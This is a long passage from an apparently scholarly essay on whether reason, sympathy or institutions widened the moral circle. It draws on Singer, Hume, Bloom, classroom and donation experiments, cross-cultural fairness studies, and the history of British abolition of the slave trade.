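Singer next argues from reasons that everyone can accept to a rule that gives equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. To apply it, a person imagines living each of the affected lives in turn and chooses what she would prefer overall. Singer defends the rule by eliminating its rivals, such as the principle that one must never lie. If people recommend that principle because everyone is better off when nobody lies, its real basis is equal concern for everyone. If they simply like it, their liking is one preference among many and should get no extra weight. If they say it is true whatever anyone wants, they must explain what such a truth could be, and in 1981 he thought nobody had given a plausible explanation.

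The last step extends equal concern beyond the group. If a woman accepts that, from the group's point of view, her family's interests matter no more than her neighbour's, she can't claim that her society's interests matter more than those of other societies merely because it is hers. Singer argues that the boundary of species is just as arbitrary. He includes only beings that can feel, because there is nothing to imagine about being a felled tree, so counting the tree's interests gives the same result as leaving them out.

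Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who start can't know in advance where they will end up. Thomas Hobbes once found a copy of Euclid open at a theorem he thought impossible, followed the proof back through the earlier proofs it relied on, and ended up convinced. Similarly, the people who first kept count by cutting notches in a stick had no idea that this would lead to square roots. Natural selection may have favoured counting because it was useful, but genes don't explain why the square root of two is irrational. On this view, ethics starts from the biology of a social animal that already helps some others, and the logic of justification determines the direction in which it develops.

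Singer also has an evolutionary argument for crediting reason, rather than feeling, with widening the circle. People who felt a general benevolence towards strangers would leave fewer offspring, he argues, so selection should have removed that feeling. The ability to reason is too useful to lose, so any wider concern that comes with it will survive too. But selection can also keep a useful feeling whose side effects don't help reproduction, such as tenderness towards infants that extends to puppies, so the argument doesn't clearly favour reason over feeling.

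### Pinker's escalator and Bloom's case against empathy

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Steven Pinker uses the escalator of reason to help explain a long decline in violence, and suggests why the escalator might have sped up. Printing and literacy exposed people to other points of view. Average scores on intelligence tests then rose a great deal during the 20th century, especially on questions that require abstract thought (the Flynn effect). Pinker suggests that people who are better at setting aside their own vantage point will also be better at seeing that it has no special authority.

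The rise in test scores came too late to explain some of the largest changes. Britain and the United States abolished slavery before anyone had devised an intelligence test, so the Flynn effect can at most help to explain later reforms, such as the end of legal segregation. Jetter's study of books also gives Pinker's argument little support, since causal words became more frequent alongside both communal and universal moral language.

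Paul Bloom supports the escalator of reason by arguing against its main rival, the view that empathy widened the circle. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he uses "empathy" to mean feeling what one believes another person feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on one person to the neglect of others, and people tend to feel it for those who are near, attractive or like themselves. He cites an experiment by Batson and colleagues in which participants learned of a ten-year-old girl waiting for treatment for a fatal illness. Those told to imagine her feelings were much more likely to move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Bloom doubts that people could have come to care about strangers impartially through empathy.

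In the afterword to the 2011 edition of his book, Singer describes another of Bloom's examples. Three-month-old babies prefer faces of the race most familiar to them, and the preference remains strong in older children. Yet people now widely condemn racial discrimination and support laws against it, even where prejudice persists. Bloom infers that reasoning must have helped them reach this view.

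There is good evidence that empathy is biased, including the football fans' responses to a rival's pain. But contact alone seems to have overcome such a bias in the students who moved to China, so reasoning isn't the only thing that can. Bloom himself recommends "rational compassion", in which concern for others' welfare provides the aim and people use reasoning to work out how to achieve it. That concern is also a felt response, so it counts as drive-based care. Bloom argues against relying on one social feeling, empathy, so other social feelings could still explain why anyone wanted to help in the first place.

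### Consistency without equal weight

Disinterested justification rules out making an exception of oneself, but by itself it allows everyone to be partial on the same terms. A patriot can consistently think that every country should put its own citizens first, and expect foreign governments to favour their citizens over her when she travels. She would contradict herself only if she let her own country do this and forbade others to. Singer himself notes that moral systems everywhere let people favour their kin, provided they allow others to do the same.

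In 1981, Singer could have answered the patriot with his argument by elimination, asking whether her rule rested on everyone's good, on mere preference or on a mysterious moral truth. But he writes in the afterword, "I no longer believe that this argument succeeds." It is a fact that my interests are some among many, but saying they are no more important than anyone else's is a value judgement. If value judgements can't be true or false, this one is no better grounded than the principles it was supposed to defeat.

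He gives an example of someone who is consistent and still rejects the rule. A runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and the only way to stop it is to push a stranger off a footbridge into its path. A person may hold that pushing him is always wrong, even if she is one of those who will die. She applies her principle to everyone and doesn't favour herself. Singer has since become more open to the idea that some moral principles are objectively true. That might vindicate equal weight, but people would have to recognise its truth, because consistency alone wouldn't lead them to it.

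It also matters who can demand a justification. The woman with the nuts has to satisfy her companions because she lives among them, but captives from another tribe and pigs can't demand reasons from her. Singer replies that a habit of reasoning, once formed, extends beyond the circumstances that produced it. He points out that versions of the golden rule appear independently in Jewish, Confucian, Indian and Stoic thought, which would be puzzling if reason had no part in ethics.

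The rule's recurrence is good evidence that people in many places discover the same test of conduct, but the rule doesn't specify who the "others" are. Singer traces the command to love one's neighbour to Leviticus, and elsewhere quotes a passage from the same book that allows Israelites to own foreigners as slaves for life but forbids them to treat one another that way. Plato argued that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks or destroy their houses, but he accepted their doing both to non-Greeks. That was an advance on caring only about one's own city. But if consistency pushes people outwards as strongly as the escalator metaphor implies, it is odd that thinkers as able as Plato stopped where they did, and that slavery lasted another two thousand years.

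Arguments for equal concern may have changed history even if they don't prove their conclusion, because an argument with a logical gap can still persuade people. But the gap between justifying one's conduct and giving everyone's interests equal weight leaves less reason to expect that people who reason more will end up with wider moral circles.

### Hume's objection

In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume argued that reason can't move anyone to act unless they already want something. A man can work out by reasoning that a well is poisoned, but reasoning alone won't make him care who drinks from it. When someone seems to master a passion by reasoning, Hume thought, a calm and lasting desire has overcome a violent one. If Hume was right, an argument that foreigners suffer as much as neighbours will have no effect on a listener who doesn't care about suffering.

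Singer largely concedes this, but adds that using a tool can change what people want. People built cars to get to places and later began driving for pleasure. He suggests that people similarly start reasoning impartially to justify themselves to others, then find that they prefer to act on their conclusions. He explains this preference using the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people find inconsistency unpleasant and try to get rid of it, much as hunger makes them look for food.

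But people can get rid of an inconsistency in more than one way. A slaveholder who believes that all men are equal can free his slaves, or he can decide that they are not fully men. Singer accepts that people often choose the easier way, and that someone could consistently make self-interest her private principle and use moral talk only to impress others. He thinks most people don't do this, because a life of hypocrisy is uncomfortable for those with natural sympathy and close ties to a community.

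The wish to be able to justify oneself to others is close to what Byrnes calls Approval Reward, so the escalator would depend partly on a social instinct, the inherited desire for other people's good opinion. The argument for including pigs would then be most likely to persuade people whose friends would respect them for accepting it.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral reasoning more often justifies a verdict than produces it. He told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many of those who condemned the couple gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and when they ran out of reasons they still said it was wrong. Singer challenges Haidt's view by citing brain scans by Joshua Greene and colleagues. The minority who would push the stranger off the footbridge showed more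 activity in regions associated with deliberate thought than the others did. This suggests that some people may overcome a strong feeling by reasoning, though the scans can't show whether the thinking caused the verdict.

If Hume's objection is right, argument seems to steer the drives more than compete with them. This may help a defender of the instincts, since argument would then need sympathy or the wish for approval to work. But it is a problem for the claim that the instincts widened the circle by themselves. If people felt sympathy for pigs only after someone had argued for it, their capacity for sympathy explains why the argument worked, but the argument is what directed that sympathy to pigs. Different arguments could have directed the same capacity elsewhere.

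### A class on the ethics of eating meat

Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but they report eating it about as often. Eric Schwitzgebel, who had found this in earlier research, expected that teaching students the arguments against eating meat wouldn't detectably change what they ate, while his two co-authors expected it would.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether studying an argument against eating factory-farmed meat changed what students bought. They divided the students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. These students discussed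 the article for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute film. The other group read and discussed an article by Singer on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students, who didn't know that anyone would examine their purchases.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the experiment with 730 students, all of whom read and discussed Rachels. About half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. This time the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, which they compared with receipts for 226 students who hadn't taken the courses. Both experiments focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to exclude most snacks.

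| Students | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: class on charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2020: class on meat, film optional | 52% | 45% |
| 2023: no class | 52% | 53% |
| 2023: class on meat, no film | 50% | 47% |
| 2023: class on meat, with film | 51% | 37% |

In the first experiment, 43 percent of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the others. The fall in meat purchases lasted at least several weeks and seems to have come from many students eating slightly less meat, since only one student's receipts clearly suggested a switch to vegetarianism.

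It is hard to say how much of this the argument caused. Students' opinions about factory-farmed meat correlated only weakly with what they bought (r = −0.13), so opinion accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in purchases. All the assistants who led the discussions on meat were vegetarians, so students may have copied people they liked. The researchers also gave out $10 vouchers for another campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used them, and about 10 percent in each group chose a vegetarian or vegan item, so there was no sign of an effect there. The students who had read Singer on charity were less inclined than the others to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge or noticed how much he was asking them to give up.

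In the second experiment, purchases fell by similar amounts whether or not the assistant was a vegetarian, which answers the worry about the assistants. The experiment also tested the argument with and without the film, and the film didn't detectably add to what students said or promised. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 56 percent without the film and from 35 to 51 percent with it. When the assistants invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid such meat for 24 hours, 41 percent of those who hadn't seen the film pledged, compared with 36 percent of those who had.

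The film may have increased the class's effect on what students bought. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the small fall in meat purchases without the film could easily be due to chance, though when Schwitzgebel and colleagues included cheaper purchases, the fall was just large enough to be statistically significant. Allowing for differences between individual students, they estimated that the class multiplied the odds that a purchase contained meat by 0.68 with the film (95 percent interval 0.52 to 0.88) and by 0.77 without it (0.60 to 0.99). These intervals overlap so much that the film may have made no difference. If it did, the result would fit Hume's view, because argument alone would have been enough to change students' opinions, while seeing suffering would have had more effect on what they bought.

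### An argument and a photograph

Appeals for money allow a more direct comparison between argument and feeling. For *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (2020), Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues recruited 1,260 American adults and analysed the answers of the 975 who passed attention and speed checks. Participants had a chance of winning $100 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a charity working on global poverty.

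Some participants first read a version of Singer's argument about the child in the pond, along with the point that people evolved in small groups and inherited a bias against outsiders, but don't have to act on it. Others saw a photograph of Aisha, a girl in Chad whom donations had helped. Two more groups received both appeals, in different orders, and a control group received neither.

| Appeal | Average donation from $100 |
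|---|---|
| None | $35.66 |
| Argument | $41.83 |
| Photograph | $45.51 |
| Argument, then photograph | $47.40 |
| Photograph, then argument | $43.94 |

The argument raised donations by about $6 and the photograph by about $10, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The photograph followed by the argument did no better than either alone, though Lindauer and colleagues had expected it to do best. The evidence that the argument raised donations at all is weak, because they used one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the argument's effect includes zero.

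A more serious problem is that both appeals opened with the same paragraph about poor children suffering from malnutrition, malaria and dirty water, which the control group didn't see. That paragraph alone could have produced the extra $6. People who read the argument also reported being about as upset as those who saw the photograph (1.76 and 1.70 on average, against 1.46 in the control group). Lindauer and colleagues accept that the argument may have worked partly or entirely through emotion. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Vieira, Wiegmann and Horvath, 2025) still describes the evidence on rational appeals and moral behaviour as inconclusive.

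### From a few weeks to several centuries

The meat experiments are good evidence that moral teaching can affect conduct. After one ordinary class, students bought less of a food they liked, apparently with nobody watching. But to produce a change over centuries, such effects would have to last and add up, and the evidence on whether they do is less encouraging. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study by Jalil and colleagues in which economics students learned how meat affects the climate and health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, but was roughly back to its old level by the end of the academic year.

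If the effect of each class fades within a year, a century of annual classes will reduce meat eating by about as much as a single class would. But if an argument permanently convinces 1 percent of the remaining unconvinced people each year, it will have convinced about 63 percent of the population after a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An experiment with a few hundred students would almost certainly miss a 1 percent effect. A small effect in a classroom is therefore compatible with argument having transformed moral life or having done very little.

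The students were also unusual by historical standards. More than a third of those in the second experiment thought that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong before the class began, and students could buy a vegetarian lunch on campus, so acting on the argument was easy for them. Villagers who depended on their pigs would have had to give up much more to act on a similar argument.

Both meat experiments tested only arguments for widening the circle. People have also argued that slavery is natural and that animals exist for human use. If students responded just as readily to a skilful argument for caring less about animals, that would show that argument influences people, but not that it tends to widen the circle. The escalator requires arguments for inclusion to persuade people more often than arguments for exclusion over the long run.

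Singer finds support for this in Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race in the United States. Myrdal observed that when Americans argued about race, one side or the other kept appealing to values that applied to all human beings, because everyone shared them. This made local prejudices harder to defend. He thought it happened most where people moved around, went to school and met outsiders, and least in isolated districts. In his account, argument helps widen the circle, but its effect depends on whom people argue with.

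Singer's other historical example concerns inheritance. Many European countries once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. France's revolutionary assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years the Napoleonic Code restored it for foreigners whose own countries didn't give equal rights to the French, and France dropped that condition in 1819. Singer sees this as reason overcoming loyalty to the group. English readers had access to the same ideas about human brotherhood, but foreigners in England didn't gain the same inheritance rights as British subjects until 1870.

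## Whether culture and institutions widened the circle

Many anthropologists and historians explain wide moral concern by norms, practices and institutions because of differences like the one between French and English inheritance law. They think children are born ready to sympathise, to copy people they respect and to follow local rules, and that the society around a child largely determines whether these dispositions lead to care or contempt for strangers.

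### How norms could extend sympathy

The philosopher Andres Luco develops this view in *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence*. He finds five components in Darwin's account of the moral sense and thinks three are enough to explain concern for all people and for animals: sympathy, the ability to judge that someone ought to do something, and a readiness to follow the community's rules. The other two are powers of reasoning, to which he gives a smaller role than Darwin did.

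Luco relies on Michael Tomasello's account of how these three originated. In that account, early humans came to depend on partners to find food, and those who proved fair and reliable found partners more easily. Later, perhaps 150,000 years ago, small bands joined into tribes of thousands. People then had to cooperate with tribe members they had never met while avoiding outsiders, who were less reliable. They used speech, dress, food and ritual to recognize which strangers belonged to their tribe. If this is right, sympathy evolved partly for kindness to some strangers, so that kindness is not a case of generalization.

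People can also extend such markers to groups far larger than a tribe. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson call symbols and rituals that make a huge population feel like one group "workarounds". A flag or a monument does this for millions of people who will never meet, and Luco thinks a belief in human rights could do it for everyone alive. A workaround adds new beings to the actual domain of tribal loyalty without having to change the loyalty itself.

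New norms still have to spread. According to Boyd and Richerson, people adopt an idea partly for its content, partly because many others hold it, and partly because the people who hold it are successful or admired. Byrnes's Approval Reward is one way that copying admired people could come to feel good in itself. Copying also allows communities with almost identical dispositions to end up with very different norms. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a version of the following example in 1978, about a riot. Suppose that in a community of 100 people, one person will adopt a norm alone, the next will adopt it once one other person has, the next once two others have, and so on up to 99. Eventually everyone adopts it. If the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first person adopts the norm.

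Copying can narrow the circle just as easily. Luco cites Brian Greenhill's study of 154 countries from 1982 to 2006, which compared each government's record on torture, political imprisonment, killings and disappearances with the records of its fellow members in international organisations. A government's record tended to be better the year after its partners had behaved well, and worse the year after they had behaved badly. Luco thinks sympathy gives inclusive norms an advantage, because contact with others and reading about their lives lead people to take their perspectives, and people more readily adopt norms that fit the feelings this produces. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, whose *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress* looks for the conditions that inclusive morality requires, doubt that biases in copying can explain why so many people came to accept inclusive morality.

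Laws against cruelty to animals, which spread across Europe in the 19th century, are a good test of Luco's account. Pet owners championed them, but people had kept pets for centuries, so pets alone can't explain the timing. James Jasper and Dorothy Nelkin's explanation is that as Europeans moved to towns, fewer of them ploughed with animals or slaughtered them, so fewer had a reason to suppress whatever sympathy they felt. On this explanation, the sympathy already existed and came to influence the law because people's work had changed. Its effects were limited, since townspeople went on eating animals that someone else had killed.

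### Fairness to strangers in 15 societies

If wide concern depends on norms, people living under different institutions should treat strangers differently. Henrich and colleagues (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, tested this with 2,148 people from 15 populations, including Hadza foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and wage workers in Missouri. They compared two explanations of why people in large societies often treat strangers fairly. One is that instincts for dealing with kin and regular partners misfire with strangers. The other is that growing societies developed norms for dealing with strangers, and people came to want to follow those norms.

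Participants played games for a sum worth a day's local wage. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of the money to give an anonymous second player. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the third-party punishment game, an onlooker can give up some of their own money to fine the first player. For each community, the researchers recorded what percentage of people's calories came from food bought in a market rather than grown, hunted or fished. They also asked participants whether they belonged to a world religion, which here meant Christianity or Islam.

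These are the differences in offers, in percentage points of the sum at stake:

| Game | 20 points more of the diet from markets | World religion, compared with a local one or none | Fully market-based with a world religion, compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 3.4 | 6.4 | 23 |
| Ultimatum | 2.0 | 10.4 | 20 |
| Third-party punishment | 2.2 | 0.5 | 11 |

The result for markets held up under several checks, and market integration alone accounted for 52 percent of the variation between populations' average dictator offers. The result for religion is much weaker. Nearly nine in ten participants belonged to a world religion, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for continent.

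Larger communities also punished more. The researchers estimate that the most common response in a community of 50 people was to accept any offer, even nothing, while in a community of 5,000 it was to punish any offer below an equal split. This makes sense if gossip is enough to keep people honest in a small camp but not in a town.

Henrich and colleagues conclude that misfiring instincts can't be the whole explanation, because everyone has the instincts and fairness varies so much with institutions. That seems right about the variation. But even the least generous population gave away an average of 26 percent of a day's wage in the dictator game, where nobody could punish them for keeping everything. A defender of the instincts could argue that this much giving doesn't depend on markets, though it may still reflect local norms about sharing, which foragers often have. The Au of New Guinea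 were one exception to the link between markets and fairness, since they bought only about 1 percent of their calories but made fairly high offers.

### Cousin marriage and trust

Some institutions may have changed how people treat strangers without anyone intending it. From late antiquity onwards, the Western Church (later the Roman Catholic Church) banned marriage between relatives, at one point even between sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy and legal adoption and encouraged couples to set up their own households. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019) argues that these rules broke up Europe's clans, and that people developed norms of trust and fairness towards strangers because they could no longer rely on a large network of kin and had to deal with outsiders.

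The researchers estimated how long each country's population, or its ancestors, had lived under the medieval Western Church, and compared this with measures of trust, fairness, conformity and individualism. An extra 500 years under the Church was associated with about 0.9 of a standard deviation more trust in outsiders relative to family, friends and neighbours. Exposure to the Eastern Church, which was less strict about cousin marriage, had no clear relation to this trust. In 92 Italian provinces, a doubling of the rate of cousin marriage was associated with about eight fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, where the average was 28. Blood donation is a good measure of generosity to strangers because donors give to people they don't know, without payment.

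Countries differ in many ways besides their marriage customs, so Schulz and colleagues also studied adults who had grown up in the same European country but whose parents had immigrated from different places. Those whose mothers came from countries with a longer history under the Western Church were more trusting, on average, and thought fairness was more common. An extra thousand years of exposure was associated with differences of 16 to 29 percent of a standard deviation across four measures. These people shared a government and an economy, so the difference must have come through their families. The researchers think families passed it on mostly through upbringing, though they don't rule out genes. They also acknowledge that it is hard to prove the Church's rules were the cause without a decisive natural experiment.

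If the medieval Church helped widen the moral circle, it is a difficult example for the view that sympathy widens on its own. The bishops who forbade people to marry their cousins were worried about incest, and any benefit to strangers came centuries later.

### Moral circles compared across countries

Trusting strangers is different from giving their interests equal weight. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured the latter more directly, using representative samples totalling 63,788 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked each person to imagine dividing $1,000, or its local equivalent, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the same country, and the other was a relative, friend, neighbour or someone of the same religion or ethnic group. Another question paired a compatriot with someone from anywhere in the world. Participants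 could not keep any of the money for themselves.

An impartial person would give half to the closer person and half to the more distant one. About 26 percent of participants did so every time, while 17 percent never gave the more distant person more than a fifth. The average share given to the stranger ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. People in countries with tight kinship networks were less impartial, as Schulz and colleagues would expect. However, people in richer countries were slightly less impartial than people in poorer ones, and educated city-dwellers were more impartial than their compatriots only in Western countries.

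This can be reconciled with the finding that markets correlate with fairness, because the two studies measured different sacrifices. People in the dictator game choose between themselves and a stranger, while people in the survey choose between a stranger and someone they are close to. A merchant may deal honestly with every customer and still leave everything to his children. Markets may therefore make people fairer to strangers without moving strangers closer to the centre of the moral circle.

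For *Moral expansiveness around the world* (2023), Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues asked 6,665 people at 41 universities in 36 countries to place 30 beings and things, from relatives to villains, animals and plants, in a diagram of moral concern. Each item scored 3 points if placed at the centre and none if placed outside the circle, so totals could range from 0 to 90. The average was 46, with a standard deviation of 13. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation, so national averages typically lay within about three points of the overall average.

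The small effect of nationality is a serious problem for the view that national culture determines the size of the circle. But most participants were young and in higher education, so they may have been more alike across countries than their compatriots are. The total score also doesn't show how people distribute their concern. Someone who puts 15 entities at the centre and excludes the other 15 scores 45, as does someone who gives 15 entities 2 points each and the other 15 1 point each. Norms also differ between families, churches and groups of friends within a country, so a small effect of nationality doesn't imply a small effect of culture.

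People tended to have smaller moral circles if they trusted others less, thought their society was falling apart, or thought their country was very unequal. A country's actual income inequality showed no relation to the size of people's circles. But *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, a survey of 67 countries, found slightly larger circles where income inequality was higher (β = 0.08, 95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.13). These results are weak and inconsistent, so they provide little evidence about whether inequality changes anyone's concern.

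The stronger correlations also have more than one explanation. Markets may teach people to be fair, but people who are already fair may find it easier to trade. Similarly, trust may widen the moral circle, or it may come more easily to people whose circles are already wide. Comparisons within countries help somewhat to separate these explanations. Cappelen and colleagues found that people who had lived through more years of democracy were more impartial, after controlling for country and age, and that among immigrants in the same country, those from more democratic countries were more impartial. But migrants aren't a random sample of the population they leave, and even if democracy does make people more impartial, these comparisons don't show how.

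### Britain and the slave trade

We can trace the causes of British abolition in order. In the 1780s, Britain was the leading slave-trading country, and its ships were taking tens of thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic each year. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Britain became the trade's main opponent within one lifetime, and for decades the Royal Navy tried to stop other nations' slave ships.

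Sympathy for enslaved people played a part. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt argues that 18th-century novels prepared readers to feel for people unlike themselves. Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* (1740) consists largely of letters from a young servant whose employer is trying to seduce her, and readers far above her in rank wept over them. Hunt thinks such reading helped make equal rights seem self-evident by the end of the century.

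The order of events fits the idea that novels widened the circle, but their readers didn't all draw the same conclusion. Thomas Jefferson thought Laurence Sterne's writings were the best course in morality ever written, yet he kept slaves all his life. Rousseau's *Julie* (1761) was very popular in France, but opponents of slavery there never gained a mass following. There is also no good experimental evidence that reading a little fiction makes people more perceptive. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that reading a few pages of literary fiction improved people's ability to recognise emotions, but Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 and found no such improvement. Reading novels for years might still have an effect.

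Campaigners gave the public more direct evidence of suffering. Thomas Clarkson collected testimony from sailors and bought shackles and thumbscrews to show audiences. Olaudah Equiano, who had been a slave, published his autobiography in 1789. That year, the London campaigners also printed a plan of the slave ship *Brookes* with more than 400 people packed into it, and Clarkson recalled that it seemed to horrify everyone who saw it. The figures are tiny and almost identical, and hardly any faces are visible. If Clarkson was right about the effect, people were responding more to what they understood about the ship than to anyone's expression. Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people gave up West Indian sugar in the early 1790s.

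Clarkson's own conversion began with an argument. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. He wanted the prize, and won it, but his reading for the essay distressed him. On the road to London afterwards, he concluded that if the essay was true, somebody ought to end the slave trade. Argument and sympathy are impossible to separate in this story. Much of his information came from a book by Anthony Benezet, a Quaker in Philadelphia, so his conversion also depended on a religious network that had been working on the question for years.

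The Quakers acted against slavery among their own members before they campaigned against it publicly. In 1776 the Philadelphia Quakers decided to expel members who refused to free their slaves. British Quakers sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade in 1783, and when campaigners founded a national committee in London in 1787, nine of its twelve members were Quakers. They brought money, printers and correspondents across the country. Clarkson felt strongly about slavery and argued well against it, but without the Quakers his prize essay might have had little effect.

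In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Brown shows that many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without trying to end it. He attributes the eventual campaign against it largely to the American Revolution. Colonists who owned slaves were accusing Parliament of enslaving them, British writers mocked their hypocrisy, and the colonists replied that British merchants supplied the slaves. Slavery became a test of each side's virtue. After losing the war, Britons worried about the moral character of their empire, and opposing the slave trade offered a way to restore it. Evangelicals who wanted to make religion respectable also found it a useful cause. On Brown's account, much of what people usually credit to compassion came from the desire to be thought well of.

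Public feeling wasn't enough to change the law. In 1792 campaigners sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 names. The House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade gradually, but the Lords stalled. Then revolution in France and an uprising of enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, made reform look dangerous, and the movement faded. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped draft a bill that banned British traders from supplying slaves to foreign and conquered colonies. To get round the opposition, its supporters presented it as a war measure against France. The ban cut off much of the trade. The following year the Commons voted for full abolition by 283 to 16, with far fewer petitions than in 1792.

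Enforcing the ban was much harder. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade took about 5,000 British lives and an average of 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, which adds up to more than a full year's income. Most of the economic loss came from higher sugar prices and lost business, so the total depends on assumptions about how the economy would have fared without the campaign. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that abolition served Britain's economic interests, but Seymour Drescher found in 1977 that the slave colonies had been growing in value when Parliament acted. If Drescher is right, Britain did give something up for people outside its circle.

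Kaufmann and Pape doubt that love of humanity explains why Britain acted against slavery. They think that the leading abolitionists mainly wanted to cleanse their own country of sin, and that governments gave way because they needed the abolitionists' votes. Freeing slaves is an extension of sympathy only if it is done out of concern for them rather than for the nation's soul. The terms of emancipation suggest that many in Parliament still gave the enslaved people's interests little weight. Parliament voted £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to go on working for them as "apprentices" until 1838.

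### What earlier centuries lacked

People in earlier centuries had the same capacity for sympathy, and some of them had good arguments. Around 380, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa preached against owning slaves at all, and asked what price could buy a being made in the image of God. As far as anyone knows, he started no movement. Ignorance wasn't the main obstacle either. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships for several years after his religious conversion, with captives chained below deck. He didn't publicly condemn the trade until 1788, when the campaign against it was already under way. Slave-ship captains saw the suffering up close and were not the first abolitionists, so encountering suffering isn't enough to extend sympathy.

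Gregory had no printing press, no network of local committees and no elected legislature to petition. He also lived in a society that used slaves at home, while most Britons in the 1780s had never owned one and could oppose slavery without disrupting their households. These conditions probably mattered, but they weren't enough on their own. The Dutch were literate, Protestant and rich, and their slaves were also overseas, yet they produced no comparable campaign and kept slavery in their Caribbean colonies until 1863. The organised Quakers and the shock of losing America were more specific to Britain. With only one British case, nobody can say whether the campaign would have succeeded without either.

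Enslaved people's own actions also helped end slavery. The uprising in Saint-Domingue ended slavery there decades before Parliament ended it in the British colonies, and a revolt by tens of thousands of people in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery was becoming unsustainable. Some of what looks like widening moral concern was a concession to people who had made it too dangerous to keep excluding them.

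### People not yet born

People who will live in 200 years can't write books or revolt, as enslaved people could, and they have no faces or cries to trigger anyone's sympathy. Someone can imagine a future child and feel for her, but she may never exist, and she can't thank or blame the living for what they do. Concern for future generations, if it survives at all, should therefore depend unusually heavily on institutions.

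Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues tested part of this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014). Groups of five people played one after another, each group standing for a generation. A group began with a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the members took 50 or less in total; otherwise, every later group got nothing. When each member decided alone, most took a sustainable amount, but a greedy minority took so much that groups nearly always exhausted the pool.

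In a second version, each member voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median, or middle, vote. Groups then consistently preserved the pool. Suppose four members want 10 units each and the fifth wants 20. If they choose separately, they take 60 and the pool does not refill, but if they vote, the median is 10, so they take 50 and it does. If each person independently has an 80 percent chance of wanting 10 units and otherwise wants 20, the pool has about a 0.4 percent chance of surviving five generations of separate choices, compared with 74 percent under voting. Participants can care equally about later groups in both cases.

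Voting also reassured people who would hold back only if others did, but it worked only when the result bound everyone. When the vote bound three members and left the other two free to take what they liked, the pool again ran out. International climate agreements have the same weakness whenever large emitters stay outside them.

The later groups in the experiment were living adults and the sums were small, so the experiment doesn't measure how much anyone would give up for people in the 25th century. Governments that have tried to represent future people have had mixed success. Wales passed a law in 2015 that requires public bodies to consider future generations and has a commissioner to monitor those bodies. Israel set up a similar commission in 2001 but let it lapse within a few years, and Hungary reduced its independent commissioner to a deputy in 2012. Future people couldn't object to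 these changes, unlike freed slaves or women with the vote.

The wish for approval may also help widen the moral circle. Lisa Zaval, Ezra Markowitz and Elke Weber reported in 2015 that people gave more to an environmental charity if they had first written about how they wanted future generations to remember them. This is only one experiment, but it suggests how the wish for approval could extend to people not yet born, though it would probably encourage building monuments as much as keeping the air clean.

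### Whether institutions only amplify existing concern

A defender of the social instincts can accept all this and reply that institutions merely amplify concern some people already have. Voting saved Hauser's pool because most participants wanted to share it. The Quakers cared about enslaved people before they organised a campaign, and a society without sympathy would presumably never have abolished the slave trade. This is plausible, and it makes sympathy, or something like it, a necessary part of the explanation.

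But institutions can also amplify greed and contempt. When the crew of the slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captives overboard in 1781, the owners filed an insurance claim for them. An English court heard the matter as a dispute about lost cargo, and nobody stood trial for murder. The merchants, insurers and judges had the same inherited sympathies as Clarkson, but their institutions gave them no occasion to use those sympathies and paid them well to ignore them. Any assessment of how well the instincts generalize must therefore consider whether a society amplifies the feelings of a Clarkson or those of a slave merchant.

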